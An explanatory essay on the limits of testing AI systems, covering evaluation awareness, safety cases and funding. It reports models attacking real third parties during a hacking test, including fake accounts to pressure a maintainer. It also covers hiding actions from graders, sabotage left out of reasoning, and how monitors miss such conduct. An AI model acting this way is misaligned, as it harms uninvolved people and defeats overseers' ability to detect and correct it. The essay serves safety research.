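OpenAI reassessed its updated GPT-5.6 models before relying on them, but a developer can't do the same when anyone can download and alter its model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied downloadable protein models that had been trained without dangerous data as a safeguard. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this safeguard was effective but might not survive fine-tuning (further training on new data). Testing the original model therefore can't show how it will behave after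 someone else fine-tunes it.

### Two agents with the same test results

With evaluation awareness, the agent can handle the same request differently in a test and in use, even though nobody has changed the agent. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about what tests can show in this situation. It uses four definitions:

- A history h is the record of an exchange so far, with everything the evaluator sent and everything the agent did.
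- An evaluation E can produce only a finite set of histories, H<sub>E</sub>.
- A signal z is anything the agent can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as a phrase in its instructions.
- A hypothesis θ specifies how the agent behaves in every possible history. It gives the probability π<sub>θ</sub>(a | h, z) that the agent takes action a after history h when it observes signal z.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the evaluator sees behaviour only in H<sub>E</sub>, some hypotheses let behaviour depend on z, and two hypotheses agree throughout H<sub>E</sub> but differ elsewhere. No test of behaviour under E can then tell these two hypotheses apart.

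The proof starts from the probability of a history, which is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the agent's actions, averaged over the signals that can occur in the test. Both hypotheses give the same probability to every action in every history and signal that the test can produce, so the products are equal and the results have the same distribution whichever hypothesis is true. Unlike Rice's theorem, this result does not depend on computation, so even an infinitely fast computer would not help the evaluator.

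Suppose the hospital starts by believing that a careful agent is 99 times as likely as one that is careful only in tests. If the two agents would behave identically in the tests, the odds are still 99 to 1 after a million clean results. Only other evidence, such as how the supplier trained the model, can change the odds.

The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which nearly states the conclusion. It doesn't require the agent to react to tests, so the theorem also holds for two ordinary programs that differ on one untested input. This is close to what Dijkstra argued in 1970. Santos-Grueiro defends the assumption by arguing that a large model is flexible enough to fit any finite set of observations in many ways. That is plausible, but it shows only that such hypotheses exist, not that training is likely to produce a model that fits one of the bad ones.

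The hospital also only needs to know how often the agent leaks, not exactly which hypothesis is true. Testing on random draws from actual use can bound that rate even when many hypotheses fit the results. This fails if the signal is present in every test and absent in use, because then no test is a fair draw from use, and two agents with identical test results could differ on every real task.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with two simulated agents that cross a small grid containing a bridge and deadly lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, but in use they are there only half the time. The first agent always avoids the lava, while the second takes a short cut through it when it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time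 and the second 48.4 per cent, about 6,000 times its test rate. Santos-Grueiro wrote the rules for both agents, so the simulation is not evidence about trained models.

### What the Llama experiment measured

Santos-Grueiro also trained a real language model, Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B, to behave differently under test. In this harmless task, the model had to output the label "refuse" if its instructions indicated an evaluation and "comply" if they indicated deployment. On prompts it had not seen in training, it always chose the right label as long as the instructions were worded as they had been in training.

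When the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9 per cent). It gave neither label in 1,920 cases, and 959 of the 960 labels it did give were "refuse", whichever situation the instructions described. Santos-Grueiro takes the drop to mean that the model selected a different policy in about 84 per cent of cases, but in most of those it gave no valid label, which is better described as confusion.

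The model had apparently learned to react to particular words, not to the idea of a test. Testers who varied the wording would have noticed a problem. A more capable model might detect a test however it was worded.

The experiment shows that a language model can behave perfectly under one evaluation and differently outside it. It can't show how common such models are, because this one was deliberately trained to behave that way.

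### How often leading models recognise a test

Evidence about ordinary training has to come from models that developers build for use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes its safety tests, gives one of the most direct measurements of how often test awareness affects a model's choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent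 for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures leave out what readers most need, which is whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. The objection seems right. A model that notices a test and chooses a more formal greeting is much less worrying than one that notices a test and decides not to leak a record.

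In an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with a tempting but illegitimate short cut. peralice compared runs with and without an opening line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the short cut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task. Both versions of the task were tests, so none of these figures is the rate in real use.

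According to Forkast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol also reports that, in tests and training, the model mentions "metagaming", or thinking about how to handle the evaluation itself, in its reasoning more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Replaying a real attack

In July 2026, a UK AISI test of models' hacking ability affected people outside the test. The models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts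 to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, asked whether better information would have stopped it. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. They then did one of two things:

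1. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet.
2. They asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Only an explicit section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" changed this, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Of the six other models in the main comparison, all but Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm someone. The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depends partly on the question. It was clear in only three models when they were asked whether the maintainer was real.

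Asking an agent about its rules is an easy test to run, but it can be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in use. The hospital could ask its agent a thousand times whether it may email a record to a patient's employer, get the right answer every time, and still not learn much about what the agent will do halfway through a difficult task.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking challenges, each offering a chance to attack an uninvolved third party.

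| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to a third party | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
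| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros at the bottom are different kinds of evidence. GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because it predicted failure, so it could attack where success is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful, which is more reassuring. But the newer Anthropic models also much more often raised the possibility that they were in a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs.

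Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The published evidence does not seem to settle the question.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it would be in use, because it may do things it would avoid if it believed the consequences were real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 per cent rate may overstate how often it would do the same on the real internet. UK AISI's separate report on the model, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), nevertheless calls the behaviour concerning, because Astra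 often attacked while expressing substantial uncertainty about whether its targets were real.

### Can more realistic tests solve the problem?

If a model can't tell a test from real work, it can't treat them differently. Santos-Grueiro proves a version of this. Let V be the largest possible difference between the probability of any set of actions in tests and its probability in use. Let I measure how much the signal reveals about whether the agent is being tested, with 0 for nothing at all. Then

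V ≤ √(2I).

If even the best possible detector, given equal numbers of tests and real tasks, can tell them apart only 50.5 per cent of the time, the rate of any behaviour by the agent can differ between them by at most one percentage point. That would rule out large deceptions, but an agent that never leaked in tests could still leak in one real task in 100. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would require the best detector to be right no more than 50.05 per cent of the time, and measuring any detector's accuracy that precisely would take about 4 million cases.

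OpenAI has made tests much more realistic with deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that the method improved estimates of risk, made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested and revealed a fault before release. For coding agents, OpenAI also simulates the results of the agent's actions. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI improved the simulator, a detector's score in comparing simulated runs with real ones rose from 11.6 to 49.5 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance.

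That is a big improvement, but another detector might succeed where this one failed, and the model under test may detect things that the detector missed. Replays are also subject to distribution shift. Forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic were more accurate than forecasts from WildChat, a collection of other people's conversations with chatbots. A hospital would probably learn more from replaying its own email than from either source, but it could not replay requests that people will make only once the new agent can fulfil them.

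### Evidence from inside the model

Two models that behave identically in every test may still work differently inside, so examining their internals can provide evidence that Santos-Grueiro's theorem does not cover. Developers have had some success with this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the grader but wrote nothing about this in its scratchpad.

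In another case, an early version of the model accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to use. It submitted the answer anyway and widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's findings, internal features associated with avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active at the time. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version.

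In both cases, investigators had an episode of bad behaviour to examine. Finding a hidden disposition in a model that has behaved well is harder, because nobody knows which features to look for. The labels given to features may also be unreliable. Ladner and Althoff found that rewording a sentence could change which features were strongest, and Santos-Grueiro notes that nobody has established that particular internal features indicate alignment that holds in every situation. Even people who read every weight can miss planted faults. Internal evidence can therefore make it more or less likely that a model has a bad disposition, but present methods can't rule one out.

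### Monitoring real use

Monitoring avoids the gap between tests and use by examining the system's behaviour in use. Its main limitation is timing, because if a monitor checks email the day after it is sent, the hospital can learn of a leak but can't undo it.

Monitoring also misses incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The search overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents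 and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring about severe incidents that leave recognisable traces, but the search would miss an incident if either pass failed to notice it.

Forkast reports that UK AISI found monitors significantly less reliable when they saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's actions than when they also saw its reasoning. In 76 per cent of the runs in which the model continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it. But reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

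Developers can improve a monitor by replaying past failures. OpenAI did this with a small set of cases in which a model had pursued misaligned actions, and its new safeguards caught considerably more of them. OpenAI judged all the cases they missed to be low severity. But this is still a test result on known failures, and it may not predict how well the safeguards catch failures that look different.

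### What tests are still good for

A test can find faults even if it doesn't resemble use. UK AISI's July evaluation took place under unusual conditions, with an open internet connection and some safeguards off, but it showed that Mythos 5 could attack a stranger to complete a task. Anthropic (2026) used simulations to look for comparable failures in models from six developers, including its own. Investigators can study such failures and try to remove their causes without knowing how often the failures would occur in use.

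Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss a failure because the model said it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 made a similar claim about a real person, and OpenAI found that models expressed a belief that they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its real internal traffic. A model that behaves badly only when it believes nothing is real will sometimes be wrong, and may then behave badly in real use.

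Tests are also useful for comparing two versions of a system, because many of the tests' flaws affect both versions alike. Suppose the hospital runs its current agent and a proposed update on the same 10,000 tests, and the current agent leaks three records while the update leaks 12. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 4 per cent of the time. The hospital therefore has good reason to delay the update, even if neither agent's leak rate in the tests is close to its true rate.

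Such a comparison still depends on the choice of tests. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In UK AISI's hacking scenarios, however, Astra attacked third parties more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct, since Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday coding but worse when an attack would help it finish a hacking challenge.

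Comparisons between versions are least reliable when one version is much better at recognising tests, because that version may leak less in the tests without leaking less in use. Testers should therefore report how often each version recognised the test, as Järviniemi and colleagues did.

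## How can proofs and tests support one safety argument?

A safety case can combine proofs and tests by splitting one broad claim into smaller ones and supporting each with the evidence that suits it. Even a proof that people only mostly trust can support a claim as much as thousands of extra tests would, but it loses most of this value if the tests can't reveal the mistake that would make the proof wrong. Anthropic's 2026 argument that its models pose little risk of catastrophe has a similar structure, but it rests on tests, monitoring and judgement.

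### A safety case for the hospital agent

Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim. A large claim usually rests on several subclaims, each with its own evidence and assumptions.

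The hospital's top claim could be that the agent is safe enough to handle the hospital's email. It might support this with five subclaims:

| Subclaim | Rests on | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The mail gateway never forwards a record number to an outside address | Proof | The proof describes the installed gateway correctly |
| Everything the agent sends passes through the gateway | Tests and inspection | Nobody adds another route later |
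| The agent discloses a record without its number in fewer than 3 in 10,000 tasks | 10,000 clean tests | The tests resemble real use, and the agent behaves the same in both |
| The definitions of "record" and "outside" cover the disclosures that would harm patients | Judgement of doctors and lawyers | They have thought of the important cases |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Judgement of the hospital's managers | The agent does about 2,000 tasks a day |

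The first three subclaims together cover every disclosure, since a disclosure either contains a record number or doesn't. The first two rule out disclosures with a record number, and the third limits how often disclosures without one happen. The first two also hold when an attacker writes to the agent, but the third does not, because its tests came from ordinary work.

Setting out the case this way shows where it is weak and what a change would affect. The third subclaim still allows about four leaks a week, so the managers may decide that the risk is unacceptable. Lee and colleagues point out that AI applications often depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. If that happened here, the hospital would have to repeat its 10,000 tests, but the proof about the gateway would still apply.

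Doubts about subclaims add up. Suppose the hospital is 95 per cent sure that the proof describes the installed gateway correctly and 95 per cent sure that no message bypasses it. It can then be at least 90 per cent sure of both, whether or not the two doubts are related.

### What a doubted proof is worth

A fairly small number of tests can make even a 10 per cent chance of a mistake much less serious for a safety case. One way to calculate this is conservative Bayesian inference. Few people can justify the complete prior that ordinary Bayesian statistics needs, so the conservative method uses only the beliefs they can defend. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, it updates every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the worst result.

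One such belief is that a system may have no faults at all, and a proof is a good reason to hold it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), which applies the method to robots, cites Littlewood and Rushby (2012) and Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) for the arguments behind partial beliefs of this kind.

Suppose testers try to send 1,000 messages containing record numbers to outside addresses, and none gets out. The failure rate is the share of such messages that get out. Before the tests, the hospital assigned a probability of 0.9 to a failure rate of zero. It had no view on how the remaining 0.1 was divided among rates above zero.

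Suppose first that a faulty system would have a failure rate of exactly q. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability (1 − q)<sup>1000</sup>, whereas a perfect system would always pass. By Bayes' rule, the expected failure rate after the tests is

0.1 × q(1 − q)<sup>1000</sup> / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)<sup>1000</sup>).

This is also the probability that the next such message gets out. It depends on q as follows:

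| Failure rate if the system is faulty (q) | Chance that it passes 1,000 tests | Expected failure rate after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.005 in 100,000 |

The system rarely fails if q is very low, and the tests would almost certainly have found a failure if q is high, so the worst value is in between. It is about one in 960, which gives an expected failure rate of about 4 in 100,000. Spreading the 0.1 over several values of q could not give a higher rate, because the hospital would get a weighted average of the rates for each value.

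With a uniform prior, which assigns zero probability to a perfect system, the same 1,000 tests lead to an expected failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. With this prior, it would take about 25,000 clean tests to reach 4 in 100,000. If the agent tried to send 730 such messages a year, the hospital should expect about 0.7 leaks a year with the uniform prior and at most 0.03 with the doubted proof.

The comparison favors the uniform prior, which is far from the worst case. Without some prior probability that the system is perfect, the conservative method cannot draw any useful conclusion from testing. The priors it has to consider then include one that assigns probability 1 to the system failing half the time, and no test result can change that probability.

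The benefit depends on how much the hospital trusts the proof. If it gave the proof a 50 per cent chance of being right, the worst-case expected failure rate would be about 28 in 100,000. At 10 per cent, the rate would be about 110 in 100,000, slightly worse than with the uniform prior. If the hospital's initial confidence is too high, clean tests do little to correct it. In the worst case for the next message, 1,000 clean tests raise a 90 per cent belief that the proof is right only to 96 per cent.

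A doubted proof helps even more over long periods. After 1,000 clean tests, the uniform prior gives about a 0.1 per cent chance that the system will stop all of the next million messages. With the doubted proof, the chance is at least 90 per cent, because a perfect system never fails. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* also notes that the worst-case prior depends on the question. For the next million messages, the worst case is a failure rate of about one in 140,000, because a system with that rate would probably pass the tests and fail later.

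### When the tests cannot reveal the mistake

The calculation assumes that the tests could expose any fault in proportion to how often it would cause failures in use. That assumption fails if the testers feed their 1,000 messages directly into the gateway. Half of the hospital's original doubt was about whether some messages bypass the gateway, and these tests would find no failures even if every real message did. The proof and the tests both rely on the assumption that there is no bypass. If it is false, the failure rate in use could be as high as 100 per cent, so the worst-case expected failure rate stays at about 5 per cent however many of these tests the testers run.

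Unrepresentative tests have a similar effect. Suppose 1 per cent of the messages in use have the record number in a type of attachment that none of the tests included. In the worst case, the 10 per cent doubt is entirely about these attachments, and a faulty gateway misses all of them. The expected failure rate is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. This is 25 times the earlier figure and no better than the rate calculated from the uniform prior without a proof.

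The tests may also repeat one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects this of tests on a nuclear reactor's safety system, which is simple enough that it could have no faults. If the system passes a long run of tests, the two main explanations are that it is perfect or that all the tests were in effect the same test. If the hospital gave these explanations prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, its confidence that its own system was perfect would level off at about 95 per cent, however many tests the system passed.

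If an assessor assumes that every system has some faults, more tests without a failure can eventually reduce their confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit. Under that assumption, a very long run without failures is hard to explain unless the tests were repeating one another, in which case they provided little evidence. An assessor who thinks the system may be perfect has another explanation for the run, so their confidence never falls in this way.

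Testers can strengthen a safety case more by looking for a mistake that the proof and the earlier tests might share than by adding more tests of the same kind.

### What a proof makes unnecessary to test

A proof can also let testers concentrate on the cases it doesn't cover. Suppose 95 per cent of the agent's tasks need only fixed sentences with a date and a time, which the hospital doesn't count as disclosures. Engineers have proved that the software sends nothing else in these tasks. In the other 5 per cent, the agent writes freely.

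If the testers drew 10,000 tasks at random, about 9,500 of them would test what the engineers had already proved. They can instead run all 10,000 tests on tasks with free text. If every test is clean, the failure rate for those tasks is below about 3 in 10,000. Since they make up only 5 per cent of the work, the bound for all tasks is

0.05 × 3/10,000 = 1.5 in 100,000.

That is 20 times lower than the bound from 10,000 random tests. Without a proof, testers who focused on requests from lawyers had less evidence about everything else, which the proof covers here. But the hospital has to monitor how often the agent writes freely, because the bound would double if that share doubled to 10 per cent.

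Proofs about where information can go also narrow the tests. If the hospital uses one agent to read records and another to send email, and engineers have proved that only one channel connects them, testers can concentrate on what passes through that channel.

A proof may also show that many cases are equivalent. For example, suppose engineers prove that the gateway uses an address only to check whether it is on the list of inside addresses. The hospital can then test one outside address and know what would happen with all the others. Gross and colleagues used a more mathematical version of this idea to prove the accuracy of small transformers while checking only a fraction of the possible inputs.

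### Testing and tracking a proof's assumptions

Tests can in turn check what a proof assumes. To check whether anything bypasses the gateway, the hospital's staff could create a fake patient record and try to send its number to an outside account by every route they know the agent can use, including calendar invitations, automatic replies and shared documents. The assumption is false if the number arrives; otherwise, the staff have evidence about the routes they tried, though there may be others. The blogger who fuzzed a verified compression library found a fault this way, in supporting software that the proof had assumed was correct.

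An assumption can also be true when the hospital writes its safety case and become false later. In *Accountable partial understanding*, the security researcher Josiah Dykstra (2026) argues that organisations will never fully understand the AI agents they use, so they should record what they have assumed, what evidence they have and what they still don't know. Someone should be responsible for each gap, and when an assumption fails, the organisation should withdraw the claims that depend on it. Dykstra suggests measuring how long this takes, which he calls invalidation latency.

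The delay can be long. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (automatic filters) and revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk after the fact. The hospital can shorten the delay by repeating the fake-record test every night and whenever the agent gets a new tool. If the test fails, the hospital should stop the agent from sending email until someone finds the cause.

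Dykstra also recommends "decoupled evidence", because an agent can now help write the code, the tests and the explanations that people use to judge it. For instance, the hospital should take its record of sent messages from the email software, not from the agent's own summary.

### How a real safety argument fared

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that as of 15 July 2026 the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. The most capable models it covered were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. The main concern is that a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

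The argument has eight main claims. The company already knows of some misalignment in its models but expects little harm from it. It considers severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all situations very unlikely, though its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. It also expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Other claims cover misalignment that someone has deliberately planted and dangers the company may have overlooked.

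Much of this argument depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's oversight. Anthropic has not observed severe misalignment in its tests or monitoring, but this is good evidence only if the models could not have hidden it. If the first claim is false, several of the others also weaken, much as a bypass would undermine both the hospital's proof and its tests. Anthropic lists this dependence among the argument's limitations, along with the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

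In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, published a review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

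Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model was not capable enough to automate this work. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the same model's potential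 for sabotage, its main disagreement was about whether evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment tests.

A reviewer who accepts a safety case's conclusion for reasons other than the ones the case gives has not accepted the case. Limited capability is a good reason to think that a present model is safe, and it may be the best one available, but it is weaker evidence about the next model, which will probably be more capable. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic had already raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment of automated research, agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

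Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step in that direction, but they use imprecise terms such as "very unlikely". One reader might take this to mean a 1 in 20 chance and another 1 in 1,000, a 50-fold difference in the estimated risk. It is also hard to say what observation would show that either reader was wrong.

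Formal proof seems to have played no significant part in Anthropic's argument. None of the eight claims is a mathematical result, and formal verification does not appear in the report's headings. The evidence comes mainly from tests, monitoring, experience with earlier models, and experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave.

Proofs could support some subclaims, particularly those about a model copying itself to outside computers. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up about a terabyte. If engineers proved that the servers could send out no more than a gigabyte a day, copying the whole model would take almost three years, however capable or deceptive it was. This conclusion would still depend on the data having no other way out and on the model not being compressible to a much smaller size. The proof would also not rule out the model deliberately doing poor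 work on safety research, because nobody can yet specify how good its best work would have been.

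## How should funders and laboratories divide their effort?

Funders and laboratories should pay for a proof when they can state exactly what must not happen, and for tests otherwise. Either is worth funding only if someone will act on the result and no one else would soon do the same work. The best division of effort therefore depends on the harm, and it changes as AI makes proofs cheaper. ARIA, the British agency that funds work on Guaranteed Safe AI, had to change its plan within two years.

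### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme's current director, Nora Ammann, writes in its May 2026 thesis that ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper.

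ARIA set aside £18 million, about 30 per cent of the budget, for machine learning. According to its programme page, ARIA planned to give the whole sum to one non-profit organisation, and funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled this part of the programme.

David Dalrymple, then the director, gave the reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund now seemed likely to arrive "by default", and Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

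The £18 million went instead to open-source tools for writing models and specifications, checking proofs, and helping people review what AI agents produce. Progress at the laboratories makes such tools more useful. Dalrymple also expects laboratories to train their models with them, because feedback from a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than feedback from a set of tests.

Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. AI is making attackers more capable, and the HACMS helicopter had already shown that verified software can withstand skilled hackers. Dalrymple adds that software projects produce results quickly, which matters if AI is going to change society soon. One early idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and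 air traffic control, whose connections once had their own wires but now run over the internet.

Cancelling the machine-learning work seems right given what ARIA knew, though it made the programme a narrower test of the original idea. Ammann still lists energy and transport as possible applications, but they come after cybersecurity, and the programme has little more than a year left.

The revised programme also pays for tests. Teams that build verified software work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each system they produce. If the red team breaks into software with a valid proof, ARIA learns that the specification or one of the assumptions was wrong.

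### How the sums compare

ARIA's budget averages about £17 million a year over three and a half years. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on alignment and control, with £15 million from the institute and its partners. In February 2025 the American funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to award about $40 million (roughly £32 million at the time).

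A single proof programme is therefore of the same order of magnitude as some of the larger funding calls for alignment research. These figures can't show which kind of work gets more money overall, because they cover different periods and leave out most of each funder's work. The categories also overlap, since the Alignment Project supports mathematical theory as well as experiments. Laboratories probably spend much more than any of these funders, but their spending is hard to divide because the same engineers and computers serve safety testing, alignment research and ordinary product development.

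Even a reliable total for current spending would not be enough to decide where more money should go. If testing already receives ten times as much money as proof, the next pound could still do more good in testing.

### What experts rank highest

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on importance and tractability. The tractability question was about what an extra $10 million could achieve, which is close to what a funder needs to know. The most promising areas in the survey concerned early warning and monitoring, including tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and deception, and better oversight of agents.

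That result favours testing, but it dates from May 2025. AI systems have since written proofs that would have taken experts many years, so the same specialists might now rate verification as more tractable. They might also rate testing lower, because models have become better at recognising when they are being tested.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent ranking, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance. The participants had in mind only proofs that would prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI sending data out without permission. Permission systems for agents, which control what an agent may do to the world outside it, ranked third.

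Specifications for high-quality red-teaming ranked second on cost-effectiveness, and formal verification was not in the top six. Both lists could be right, because a proof that no model can copy itself out of a data centre may be very valuable but expensive, while a good standard for red-teaming costs little to write.

Some of the people behind the ranking have a commercial interest in it. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to laboratories and governments and helped design the interviews and workshop. Another co-founded Watertight AI, whose products fit the recommendations on agents and formal verification. Gekker and colleagues disclose these interests, and independent reviewers looked specifically for bias. The two companies' interests favour different methods, so together they don't obviously favour tests over proofs. A bigger limitation is that the ranking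 is about security. A participant who considers proofs essential for protecting a model from theft may have no view on whether proofs can make the model honest.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the Consensus, has a broader scope and draws on the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its priorities include evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check the oversight itself, now that developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems.

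Their agenda has a separate chapter on verification, but they use the word more broadly than formal methods researchers do. The chapter includes adversarial testing of groups of agents, so a funder who reserved a tenth of a budget for "verification" could spend all of it on work that produces no proofs.

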